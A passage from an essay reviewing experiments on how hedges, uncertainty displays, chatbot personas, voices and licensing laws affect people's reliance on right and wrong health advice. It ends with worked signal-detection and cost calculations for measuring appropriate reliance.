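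The group without AI did at least as well as any of the others, but the researchers had arranged for the AI to be wrong half the time, so this result doesn't mean that people should avoid AI. When the AI didn't hedge, it raised accuracy from 77.9% to 88.5% on questions it got right, but lowered it from 64.7% to 33.0% on questions it got wrong. If people reacted the same way to a more accurate system, the gains would outweigh the losses once it was right about 75% of the time. If it was right 95% of the time, people would get about 86% of the questions right with the AI and 77% without it.

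Hedges seem to have made people more discerning as well as more doubtful. A first-person hedge lowered people's accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right, but raised it by more, from 43.6% to 52.0%, when the AI was wrong. Even with the hedge, people still answered incorrectly nearly half the time when the AI was wrong.

This is surprising, because Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random. A hedge was as likely to appear on a right answer as on a wrong one, so people couldn't have used it to tell which answers were wrong. They must have found out some other way, most likely because the hedges prompted them to check. In the first-person group, people reported using their own internet search for 34.1% of hedged answers, compared with 23.0% of unhedged answers.

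People in that group were also more accurate when a wrong answer had no hedge (43.6%) than people who never saw hedges (33.0%). Seeing a few expressions of doubt may have made them more careful with all the answers. Kim and colleagues estimated the two figures separately and didn't test the difference between them, so the difference may not be real.

Hedging at random would probably do harm if the AI were usually right. If it were right 90% of the time and people reacted to each first-person hedge as they did in the experiment, their accuracy would fall by 3.0 points on the 90% of hedged answers that were right and rise by 8.4 points on the 10% that were wrong. Overall, their accuracy on hedged answers would fall by about two points. As models improve, it matters more that they hedge only the answers that are likely to be wrong.

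A hedge also helps only if people can check the answer. Kim and colleagues' participants could, because they had links and a search engine, and their questions were factual with definite answers. A hedge would help the man with the tight chest only if it led him to get an ECG or call a nurse.

Companies may also be reluctant to use first-person hedges, the wording that works best, because people who saw them were less willing to use the system in future. Their willingness averaged 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for people who saw no hedges and 3.36 for people who saw impersonal ones. The groups hardly differed in how competent, honest and well-meaning they believed the system was, so this experiment gives little support to the idea that admitting doubt makes a chatbot seem more honest. A few participants suspected that the hedges were there to protect the company from blame or to make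 the system look thoughtful.

### When more detail becomes a reason to trust

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether a more precise hedge helps more than a simple one, using 192 people and a similar set of eight medical questions. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had again answered four correctly and four incorrectly. One group saw only the answers, and the other groups each saw the answers with one of three displays of uncertainty.

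The simplest display was a single score for the whole answer. Another showed the answer's reasoning as a diagram of arguments for and against the conclusion, with a score for each. The most detailed display shaded individual words in red, with darker shades for higher uncertainty.

| | No display | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Individual words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
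| Gave the right answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

Villavicencio and colleagues found that marking individual words increased agreement with the AI, the opposite of what a warning should do. They found no sign that the extra agreement was mainly with correct answers, and none of the displays reliably changed accuracy. The increase was fairly small and they tested many outcomes, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

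The reasoning diagram didn't increase agreement, but it reduced checking. People with the diagram clicked on a source link for 31.8% of the questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without a display. They searched the web for 24.7% of the questions, compared with 34.2%. They checked less even though they were less confident in their own answers.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a kind of check. Someone who has read the arguments for and against a conclusion, each with a percentage, may feel that they have already examined it. But the same model produced the answer, the arguments and the percentages, so the man with the tight chest would in effect be using the chatbot to check its own answer.

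A display like this might also make an answer seem neutral, because it includes points against its own conclusion. The exact figures could encourage the belief that machines are precise, which is central to the machine heuristic. Villavicencio and colleagues didn't measure either belief, so these are only possible explanations.

Word-by-word marking has a further problem, which is that it measures something other than truth. Each score depended on how likely the model had been to write that particular word:

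uncertainty of a word = 1 − probability the model gave to that word

Suppose a model writes "You probably have indigestion," having given "probably" a probability of 50% and "likely" 45%. The score for "probably" would be 50%, and the display would shade it red, although "likely" would have meant the same thing. If the model had given "indigestion" a probability of 97%, its score would be only 3% and the word would look safe, even if the man was having a heart attack. A reader could easily assume that somebody had checked the unshaded words.

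The scores in the experiment weren't especially accurate either. Villavicencio and colleagues wanted a realistic test, and current systems are often overconfident, so they used the scores as the model produced them. More accurate scores might have led to better decisions. Nearly all the participants also had university degrees, and many already checked the AI's answers without any display, which left less room for improvement.

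Figures may also help some people more than others. They improved the trained doctors' scores in the trial of behavioural nudges but didn't help the laypeople in Xu and colleagues' skin study when the AI was wrong.

Even a system with an accurate probability may describe it badly. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of simulated predictions and asked them to choose a phrase for each, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and to describe how uncertain each prediction was. The models usually chose the same phrase when shown the same numbers again, but their phrases didn't closely follow the size of the numbers, especially for uncertainty. Changing the subject, for example from cancer to restaurants, could affect the choice even when the numbers stayed the same.

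Most of the nine models were small, although they included OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4. The test of uncertainty may also have been too harsh. Even the least certain predictions varied by only about seven percentage points, so a model could reasonably have called none of them "completely uncertain", but Cerda-Mardini and colleagues penalized models for leaving phrases unused. The likelihood results are less affected by this problem, and they are still a reason not to assume that "probably" means the same thing each time a chatbot uses it.

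Stated uncertainty is therefore the only one of the three disclosures with evidence that it makes people more discerning, and that evidence comes mainly from one simple form, the first-person hedge. Kim and colleagues found that these hedges led people to reject more wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones. Villavicencio and colleagues' more detailed displays didn't have this effect, and one of them seems to have made people less doubtful.

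### How sure a chatbot would have to be

An accurate confidence estimate can still mislead someone who doesn't know how much confidence the decision requires. Suppose the chatbot tells the man with the tight chest that there is a 95% chance he has indigestion, and the figure is correct. He may well decide that he can safely go to bed.

On the earlier invented figures, he should go to hospital if the chance that he needs hospital care is above about 0.5%. If only a fifth of the remaining 5% were heart attacks, his risk would be 1%, twice that limit. He should then go to hospital even if the chatbot's confidence is perfectly calibrated.

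The chatbot would be more useful if it stated the uncertainty in terms of what he should do. It could say that indigestion is the most likely cause, but that it can't rule out a heart attack without a heart tracing and he should get one tonight. Denecke and Gabarron recommend roughly this kind of warning, which identifies the specific danger and what the person can do about it. Their study didn't isolate the effect of such a warning, and Kim and colleagues tested only general expressions of doubt.

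A warning like this would also have to be used selectively, or people would start to ignore it, as the operators Parasuraman and Riley described did with false alarms.

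## Whether a human-like or machine-like persona changes reliance

A chatbot's persona affects the whole conversation, unlike a warning or hedge, which changes only a few words of an answer. Some designers want health AI to seem mechanical so nobody mistakes it for a clinician, and others want it to be warm so people talk to it openly. The few experiments so far suggest that a warm or chatty manner can make people more willing to accept wrong answers, although a human-like voice made no detectable difference in one study. There is little evidence so far that a machine-like manner makes advice seem more objective.

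### The case for a machine-like AI and the case for a warm one

Milford, Herger and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting xenomorphic patient-facing AIs*, argue that medical AI should not imitate people. They propose "xenomorphic" design, which emphasises a system's non-human features so that patients can easily tell it from a doctor. They object that human-like systems draw on a culture's prejudices about who looks trustworthy, and may compete with the relationship between patient and doctor. Such systems can also cause the "uncanny valley" effect, the unease people feel at something almost but not quite human. *Xenomorphic design could redefine patient facing medical AI* summarises the aim as a non-human helper that works alongside clinicians, rather than an artificial doctor.

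Suppose the man with the tight chest is talking to a chatbot called Anna, which says it is sorry he's having such a worrying evening. He may feel that Anna cares about him, and so assume it would have told him if the problem was serious. But nobody has examined him or will call in the morning to see how he is. A system with no name that expressed no sympathy would give him less reason to make this mistake.

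One argument for giving health chatbots a warm persona is that patients say they want one. The review *Factors Influencing the Acceptability, Acceptance, and Adoption of Conversational Agents* found that human-like qualities critically influenced whether patients accepted these systems in 49 of 73 studies. Patients wanted health chatbots to be caring, funny, honest and supportive, and many came to call the chatbot a friend. *The Influence of Anthropomorphic Cues on Patients’ Perceived Anthropomorphism* recommends smiles, greetings and thanks, on the grounds that they can raise trust and reduce privacy worries, and that people who trust a system tell it more.

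What people tell a chatbot matters a great deal, since missing information was a large part of why Bean and colleagues' participants did so badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plain chatbot gives wrong advice to 10% of its users and half of them follow it, so 5% of all users act on wrong advice. A warm chatbot gets people to describe their symptoms more fully, so it gives wrong advice to only 7%, but 60% of them follow it. Then 4.2% of all users act on wrong advice, so the warm chatbot does less harm even though its users are more likely to believe it when it's wrong.

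Whether warmth makes people disclose more is uncertain. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* describes mixed results for chatbots that talk about their own supposed feelings. One encouraged people to share deeper thoughts over time, but in another study even a chatbot's intimate disclosures created no closeness. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* notes that fear of stigma may stop people from talking about their mental or sexual health. Someone embarrassed about a symptom might tell more to a plain machine than to something that seems to be a person.

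In a University of Surrey study reported by Healthcare in Europe, a chatbot invited patients to chat to it "as if I am a real person", and many found this suspicious. Doris Dippold, who led the study, concluded that human-like features can build rapport but undermine trust when they clash with patients' expectation of transparency.

### A neutral tone and perceived neutrality

A machine-like design may encourage overreliance by making the AI seem neutral. If designers take away Anna's name and sympathy, the man may stop imagining that she cares about him. But he may then treat "indigestion is the most likely cause" as he would a thermometer reading, and think it more objective than it is.

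A machine-like persona could change reliance through perceived neutrality only if it changes what people believe about the source. A neutral tone, without enthusiasm, sympathy or emojis, doesn't necessarily make people think the source is impartial. An insurer's automated phone line has a flat tone, but a caller whose claim it has just refused is unlikely to think it impartial. A warm friend with nothing to sell can still seem to have no stake in which painkiller you buy.

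A machine-like manner could also make people more doubtful. A flat, mechanical reply might trigger either the positive form of the machine heuristic (machines are objective) or the negative form (machines lack judgment). Machine-like design would increase overreliance on wrong answers if it mostly strengthens the positive form, and reduce it if it mostly strengthens the negative one.

In the German sunscreen experiments, static text seemed less objective than a conversation that appeared line by line, which is some evidence that a machine-like manner doesn't strengthen the positive form of the heuristic. A more recent experiment measured both forms while people read false health claims.

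### False health claims from a chatty assistant

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar ran a preregistered experiment with 477 adults, who thought they were helping to test a new health assistant. The assistant gave everyone false information. It claimed, for example, that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, Penn State news release).

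The researchers randomly assigned people to a more or a less conversational version of the assistant. Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, describes a scripted assistant called Aida. The conversational version added greetings and small talk, referred back to details from the start of the chat, and displayed its replies letter by letter as if someone were typing.

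People trusted the conversational version of Aida more, although its claims were just as false. Liao and Sundar found that the conversational style weakened the negative machine heuristic, so people were less inclined to think of Aida as a mechanical thing with no judgment or feeling for others. But the style did not make Aida seem more accurate or objective, according to Век.

Perceived neutrality therefore doesn't explain why people trusted the chatty version more. Its conversational manner seems to have removed one of the usual reasons for doubting a machine, without making it seem more objective. This modestly supports Milford and colleagues, because a plainer system would leave that doubt in place. The explanation is less certain than the effect on trust, because the researchers randomised Aida's style but only measured people's beliefs about machines. Several features also changed together,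 so it isn't clear whether the small talk, the typing effect or the references to earlier details mattered most.

Aida was spreading misinformation in this experiment, so more doubt would look like an improvement. If Aida had given good advice, the same doubt could have led people to reject it. Someone who thinks machines lack judgment has no particular reason to doubt the claim about ginger more than a correct warning about chest pain.

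Liao and Sundar also tested whether fact-checking helped. They divided people into four groups, with both versions of Aida in each:

- One group had no way to check the claims.
- Another saw a cue about verification but couldn't check anything. McVerry describes it as a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, while Век describes it as a button that didn't work.
- A third had to click a button to check the information before they could go on.
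- The last group could click the button or skip it.

The cue alone made almost no difference to trust. People who checked the information found it less credible and trusted Aida less. When checking was optional, only 61 of 122 people did it. An optional tool can therefore help the people who use it but leave many others believing a false claim.

The group that had to click provides better evidence that checking itself works, because people who check voluntarily may already have been more suspicious. But the experiment tested checking only on false information. A useful tool would also have to support correct answers, so that it doesn't lead people to distrust everything. The experiment also measured only ratings of trust and credibility, so it's unknown how many people would have acted on the advice.

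A claim about ginger and cancer is easier to fact-check than most personal advice. With a good tool, the man with the tight chest could learn that indigestion can cause chest tightness. He might take this as confirmation, although it wouldn't show whether indigestion was causing *his* tightness.

### A warm chatbot that gives wrong answers

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) recorded what people chose as well as what they thought. It analysed 199 people's answers to six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer. Each person saw three right chatbot answers and three wrong ones. The questions were about general knowledge, not health. One asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants.

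The researchers assigned half of the participants to a neutral chatbot and half to a warm one. To keep the information the same, they had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral answers. The warm versions opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with a friendly offer to explore the subject further.

When the chatbots were wrong, people agreed with the warm one more often than the neutral one. The coefficient was 0.72, so the odds of choosing the warm chatbot's wrong answer were about twice as high (*e*^0.72 ≈ 2.05). In a hypothetical example, a person with a 40% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 58% chance of accepting one from the warm chatbot.

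The effect of warmth was nearly as large when the chatbot was right (a coefficient of 0.66) as when it was wrong, though the result for right answers just missed statistical significance (*p* = .057, compared with .030 for wrong answers). Two estimates this close give no reason to think that warmth worked differently in the two cases. It probably made people somewhat more likely to agree with the chatbot in general, which increases overreliance on wrong answers and reduces underreliance on right ones.

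Warmth also had no significant effect on accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. Agreement can rise without accuracy falling because each question had three wrong options, and someone who switches from another wrong answer to the chatbot's is no less accurate. In medicine, which wrong answer someone picks can matter more. A man who mistook his heart attack for a collapsed lung would still go to hospital, but he would not if he mistook it for indigestion.

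Yazan and colleagues' statistical model may hide part of the effect of warmth. It adjusts for how much people trusted chatbots in general, but the researchers measured this trust only after people had used one of the two chatbots. If the warm chatbot raised that trust, and the trust made people agree more, the adjustment would remove some of the effect the study was trying to measure.

Participants could search the web or ask another chatbot, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened. Whether they checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for every question and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check, but the chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect. Visiting more ordinary web pages didn't make people more accurate, though the researchers had written most of the questions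 so that sources conflicted and search results could mislead.

The "neutral" chatbot wasn't especially machine-like. Participants rated its warmth at 4.78 out of 7, above the middle of the scale, and the warm chatbot's at 5.66. Yazan and colleagues therefore compared a fairly warm chatbot with a warmer one, so their results can't show how people would respond to the kind of system Milford and colleagues have in mind.

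They also didn't ask whether either chatbot seemed unbiased. People agreed less with the neutral chatbot than with the warm one, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if a neutral tone made people think the source was neutral and defer to it for that reason. Perhaps the tone didn't affect perceived neutrality, or perhaps it did and the effect of warmth was stronger.

### The same diagnosis in two voices

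Voice is a more direct way to vary how human a system seems, because the words can stay the same. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, asked 81 people to diagnose patients from short written descriptions. Each person read eight cases, giving 648 trials in total. For each case, they chose one of three diagnoses, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, listened to a spoken recommendation from an AI, and answered again.

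The AI followed a script, agreeing with whatever diagnosis the person had chosen in half of the cases and arguing for a different one in the other half. Everyone heard four cases in a human-like voice, with audible breaths and the German equivalent of "um", and the other four in a flat synthetic voice that the researchers had lowered and slowed a little.

The AI's advice was only a few spoken sentences, yet people changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials when it disagreed with them. They did so in 1.2% of trials when it agreed.

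Agreement raised confidence by almost a point, from 4.46 to 5.42, while disagreement lowered it by only 0.09. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues take this as a sign of confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to information that supports what one already believes. But the small drop is an average across people who kept their diagnosis, whose confidence fell by 0.36 points, and people who switched, who were slightly more confident in the new diagnosis than in the old one.

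People often have good reason to become more confident when a second opinion agrees, so the result isn't clear evidence of bias. But this AI's agreement was no evidence that a person was right, because it was scripted to agree whatever the person chose. Sycophantic chatbots can behave almost the same way, and users whose guesses they repeat may become much more confident without having learned anything.

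The voice did not significantly affect how often people changed their diagnosis, how confident they became or how long they took. The cases where the AI disagreed with the participant are the most useful here, because switching meant giving up their own view for the AI's. The fitted model implies that a typical participant would switch in about 45% of these cases with the human-like voice and 42% with the machine-like one.

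A gap of three points is small, but the study couldn't measure it precisely. People heard only 162 disagreements in each voice, so the study could easily have missed a true difference of ten points. The comparison of confidence was more precise, and it suggests that the voice changed the effect of agreement by at most about a third of a point in either direction.

Participants rated the human-like voice as warmer, more natural and more trustworthy than the machine-like one, but no more competent. They still followed both about equally. Other experiments have also found a gap between stated trust and reliance. Participants may have cared more about how competent the voice seemed.

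The study can't show whether either voice led to overreliance, because the researchers didn't designate any diagnosis as correct. They weren't medically trained and wrote the cases from an artificially generated dataset, so they avoided treating its answers as the truth. Some people who switched diagnoses may have moved to a better one. The study also used a convenience sample. Sixteen people joined at a live event in return for a slice of pizza, the rest came from the researchers' extended personal networks, and 85% were under 35.

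The study also did not fully test xenomorphic design, because participants thought both voices sounded fairly artificial and the machine-like one still imitated a woman speaking German. A system with an unmistakably non-human persona and its own way of displaying information might have a different effect.

### Advice from a colleague or from the health department

A persona can also suggest whom the chatbot speaks for. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) compared four WhatsApp chatbots in a study of 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India. These workers, known as ASHAs, are typically women with a high-school education who support mothers and newborns in their own communities. All four chatbots gave the same health advice, but one used stories about other ASHAs, another described what most ASHAs do, a third used the formal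 voice of the health department, and the last was neutral.

The workers liked the storytelling chatbot best, but often trusted it even when its advice was wrong. They liked the health department's voice least, but its bureaucratic tone prompted them to pause, check the advice against other information and resist it when something seemed inconsistent. Both effects were stronger when official guidance conflicted with local conditions.

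This is some of the better evidence that an impersonal manner can make people more discerning, not just more distrustful. The workers followed advice given in the official voice when it was right and were more willing to reject it when it was wrong. The evidence also shows that users' preferences are a poor basis for choosing a persona, since the version the workers liked best misled them.

The results may not carry over to patients. An ASHA has some training and knows the local families, so when a formal message makes her stop and think, she can use that knowledge to judge it. A layperson might pause just as long and still be unable to judge the advice. A health department also differs from a machine, because the workers already knew it as an institution and may have been used to instructions from it that didn't fit the villages where they worked.

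### Job titles and medical licences

Some chatbot personas claim a profession. ICT&health's *The psychology of trust in health chatbots* describes a chatbot that gave users a made-up licence number along with medical advice. Gretchen Chapman, who studies decision-making at Carnegie Mellon University, explains in the article that most people lack the time or knowledge to check an expert's claims. They rely on credentials, titles, technical language and confidence, all of which a chatbot can easily imitate.

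California's AB 489, which took effect on 1 January 2026, extends existing rules against false medical titles to companies that develop or deploy AI. These companies may not use terms, letters or phrases in an AI system or its advertising that imply a licensed person is providing the advice or care. The state's professional licensing boards can enforce the law, and each prohibited use counts as a separate violation. Nevada passed a law in 2025, AB 406, that stops companies from presenting an AI system as a therapist or as able to provide mental health care.

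The evidence for these laws is strongest where a chatbot poses as a human professional. In the label experiments, people trusted the same text more when they thought a doctor had written it, even when an AI had actually written it. A chatbot that gives a false licence number would gain that extra trust, and its users would lose any caution an AI label might have given them.

There is less evidence that an openly artificial title does the same, since Landrum and colleagues' participants rated an "AI nurse" no more competent than ChatGPT. That result also doesn't suggest that removing a title backfires by making the system seem more like an objective machine. But these experiments measured opinions, and there seems to be no study yet of whether people follow wrong advice less often where such a law is in force.

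The laws can be justified without that evidence. A licence shows that somebody has passed an examination, and it means a board can investigate a nurse who gives reckless advice and stop her from practising. A made-up licence number falsely implies that patients have this protection. Banning such numbers is worthwhile even if patients would have followed the AI's advice without them.

Banning chatbots from using medical titles leaves most of a persona unchanged. A chatbot that never calls itself a doctor can still use a cardiologist's vocabulary, ask questions in the order a doctor would, and tell a man with chest tightness that it understands how worried he must be.

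## How to measure appropriate reliance on health advice

A ban on medical titles, a warning or a plainer persona is useful if it leads people to follow wrong advice less often without rejecting too much right advice. To test this, researchers have to record people's decisions and report them separately for right and wrong advice. Many studies of health chatbots have only asked people for their opinions. Even studies that record decisions can summarise them in a way that makes distrust look like good judgment.

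### Why questionnaires can't show overreliance

People who report the same trust in a chatbot can differ greatly in how often they follow its wrong advice. To measure overreliance, a study therefore has to give people some wrong advice and record whether they follow it.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and concludes that trust ratings don't necessarily show whether people rely on a system appropriately. People can rate a system highly just because it agrees with them.

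Asking people how much they rely on AI gives only a rough measure of how much they actually do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the system more followed its recommendations more often, but the correlation was only 0.43. Their answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the AI. The correlation with following *wrong* recommendations could be even weaker.

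People also can't reliably report whether their own trust is well calibrated. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea about a system each had chosen. Those who trusted their system more were more likely to think their trust matched its performance, and those who thought so relied on it more. Rehman acknowledges that the survey had no independent measure of how well the systems performed, so it can't show that anyone's trust was justified. Someone who greatly overtrusts a chatbot would probably also say they trust it about the right amount.

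### Counting decisions about right and wrong advice

The simplest behavioural measures are two acceptance rates:

H = right advice accepted ÷ all right advice given

F = wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice given

The letters stand for "hits" and "false alarms". F is the rate of overreliance, and 1 − H is the rate of underreliance.

When the advice is a number, researchers can instead use the weight of advice, which Logg and colleagues used to measure the fraction of the distance people move from their first estimate towards the advice. A man who thinks there is a 40% chance that his chest pain is serious might lower his estimate to 16% after a chatbot puts the chance at 10%, which gives the advice a weight of 0.8. Whether he was wise to do so depends on how good the 10% estimate was, so researchers should calculate the average weight separately for good and bad advice. The measure can't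 be used when the advice equals the person's first estimate, because the formula then divides by zero.

Acceptance rates have a different weakness, which is that they count coincidences as reliance. A woman who already thinks her rash is harmless may read a chatbot's wrong reassurance and do nothing, as she would have done anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by asking people for an answer, showing them the advice and then asking again. They count only cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first and one of them was right:

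relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to match right advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice

Both ratios run from 0 to 1, and someone who relied on advice perfectly would score 1 on each. Schemmer and colleagues tested them with 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Among people who saw only the AI's verdict, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%.

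In the study by Schemmer and colleagues, people switched answers about equally often whether the AI was right or wrong. They changed 29.6% of their wrong answers when the AI was right and gave up 28.1% of their right answers when it was wrong. The researchers took the 71.9% of right answers that people kept as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice, but stubbornness can also produce a high score. The score therefore means little without the share of wrong answers people changed.

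A second group also saw which words in the review had influenced the AI. They switched to right advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.6% of the time, which shows a little more discernment than the first group. The increase in switching to right advice was only just statistically significant. Average trust in the AI was 4.45 out of 7 without the highlighted words and 4.40 with them, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the change.

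These ratios leave out one of the most worrying cases in health, when the man with the tight chest suspects something he ate and the chatbot agrees that he has indigestion. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that such cases are excluded because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. Yet the man might have called a nurse if the chatbot hadn't agreed with him. To detect this effect, researchers need to include a comparison group that gets no advice and record whether people seek help as well as what they think is wrong.

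Studies also define overreliance differently. In 10 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, researchers counted every wrong final answer that matched wrong advice, including answers people would have given anyway. In another 10, researchers followed Schemmer and colleagues' approach. Overreliance rates from these two groups of studies can't be compared directly.

### Telling discernment from distrust

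If a warning lowers acceptance of both correct and incorrect advice, researchers can use signal detection theory to tell whether people became better at judging advice or only harder to convince.

Imagine that every answer leaves the reader with an impression of how sound it is. Right answers tend to leave a better impression than wrong ones, but there is a lot of overlap. The reader accepts any answer that seems sound enough to pass a certain threshold. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions left by right and wrong answers. Bias, written c, describes where the reader sets the threshold:

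d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) ÷ 2

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A person with a d′ of 0 accepts right and wrong advice equally often. A person with a negative c tends to accept advice, and one with a positive c tends to reject it.

Here is an invented example of a chatbot with and without a warning:

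| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (H) | 90% | 70% |
| Wrong advice accepted (F) | 60% | 31% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03 | 0.52 + 0.50 = 1.02 |
| Bias (c) | −0.77 | −0.01 |

The warning cuts overreliance almost in half, but discrimination stays at about 1.0, so people are no better at telling right advice from wrong. They reject more of both because they have raised their threshold for accepting advice.

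With the warning, the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice grows from 30 to 39 percentage points, and the ratio of the two rates rises from 1.5 to 2.3. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) uses a ratio of this kind as an overall score for appropriate reliance. By either of these simple measures, the warning seems to improve people's judgment, but a stricter threshold for accepting advice is enough to explain both increases.

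This conclusion depends on the assumption that impressions of right and wrong answers follow bell curves with the same spread. Two acceptance rates aren't enough to test that assumption, but researchers can test it by asking people how confident they are in each decision, or by trying several warnings of different strengths and checking whether the results fall along the expected curve.

By the same calculation, a hedge on a particular answer in Kim and colleagues' experiment seems to have made people more doubtful of it but hardly any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the group that saw "I'm not sure, but" on half of the answers, the hedge lowered acceptance of right answers from 92.2% to 89.2% and of wrong answers from 56.4% to 48.0%. The second drop is larger in percentage points, but the two are similar on the bell curve, where three points near 90% are about as large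 a shift as eight points near 50%. Discrimination was 1.26 without the hedge and 1.29 with it.

The difference between groups is more encouraging. People who never saw a hedge accepted 88.5% of right answers and 67.0% of wrong ones. Their discrimination was 0.76, well below that of people who saw some hedges. These are rough calculations from Kim and colleagues' published estimates, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

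A measure of appropriate reliance that pools right and wrong advice can rise just because people follow the AI more, provided the AI is usually right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised such a measure by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations had no detectably different effect on how often people followed right and wrong advice, so the higher score doesn't show that people got better at telling them apart. When the AI was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them.

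People can also be too reluctant to follow AI. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets covering more than 41,000 decisions; four of the datasets were on medical diagnosis. When the AI disagreed with people's first answers, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. Those pooled rates give a discrimination of about 0.4 and a bias of about 0.6, so people weren't very good at telling right advice from wrong and were also inclined to reject the advice.

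Berger and colleagues compared this with asking a second person who hadn't seen the AI's answer to settle the disagreement. The second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong. Discrimination was hardly better, at about 0.5, but accuracy over all the decisions rose by 4.5 percentage points. Accuracy rose because the second person sided with the AI more often, and the AI was right 77% of the time.

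These formulas can fail in small experiments. If someone sees four right answers and accepts all of them, H is 100% and z(H) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a standard correction, which adds half a case to the number accepted and one to the total. Four out of four becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. With so few cases, the correction affects the result a good deal, so collecting more decisions is safer.

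### How often the advice is wrong, and what a mistake costs

A warning that breeds distrust can still be worth having. Whether it is depends on how often the advice is wrong:

errors = share of advice that is right × (1 − H) + share that is wrong × F

If half the advice is wrong, the invented warning reduces errors from 35% of decisions to 30.5%. If only 5% is wrong, the warning raises errors from 12.5% to about 30%, because people now reject a lot of good advice. With these acceptance rates, the warning reduces errors only if more than about 41% of the advice is wrong.

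Many experiments make half the advice wrong, including those by Kim and colleagues, Villavicencio and colleagues, and Yazan and colleagues. Schemmer and colleagues' AI was 86% accurate, but they selected the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. Researchers do this to get enough wrong answers to measure how people respond. But half is far above the error rates of the best current systems, so a warning that raised accuracy in such an experiment could lower it in ordinary use. Participants who notice that the AI is often wrong may also accept its advice less readily than they would at home.

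Researchers can partly correct for this by measuring H and F in the experiment and then putting a realistic error rate into the formula. This assumes that people accept advice at the same rates when errors are rarer.

The formula also counts every rejection of correct advice as an error, although a man who calls a nurse instead of following correct advice to stay at home may lose only ten minutes. It weights all errors equally, which is clearly wrong for chest pain.

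Under the harm values invented earlier, a needless trip to hospital counts as one unit and sitting out a heart attack as 200. In this example, a chatbot tells 100 people with chest pain to stay at home, and it is wrong about five of them. Without the warning, on average 9.5 people make a needless trip and 3 sit out a heart attack, for a total harm of 609.5 units. With it, 28.5 people make a needless trip and 1.55 sit out a heart attack, for a total of 338.5. The warning more than doubles the number of errors but nearly halves the harm. At this error rate, it reduces total harm whenever following wrong advice is more than about 13 times as harmful as rejecting right advice.

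Now suppose that the chatbot tells 100 people to go to hospital and is again wrong about five. Rejecting correct advice is now the mistake that causes 200 units of harm. If people respond to the warning in the same way, the total harm triples, from about 1,903 units to 5,702. The same warning therefore helps people told to stay at home but harms people told to go to hospital. Averaging an experiment's results over both kinds of advice hides this difference.

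The ideal threshold follows from the same quantities. A person should accept an answer if the impression it leaves is more typical of right answers than of wrong ones by at least this factor:

(share of advice that is wrong × cost of following it) ÷ (share that is right × cost of rejecting it)

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* uses this kind of rule to define overreliance as a threshold "too lenient for the stakes". For someone with a discrimination of 1.02, when 5% of the advice is wrong, the best threshold depends heavily on how harmful the errors are. If all errors are equally harmful, that person should accept more than 99% of answers, including nearly all the wrong ones. If the chatbot is telling people with chest pain to stay at home, the person should accept less than 4% of its right answers.

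Someone with that little ability to judge the advice shouldn't rely on it to decide whether to stay at home. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly distinguishes losses caused by relying on AI too much or too little from losses caused by failing to tell cases apart. A warning can reduce the first kind by changing the threshold, but reducing the second requires better information, which for chest pain means a heart tracing.

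### What tests of AI models leave out

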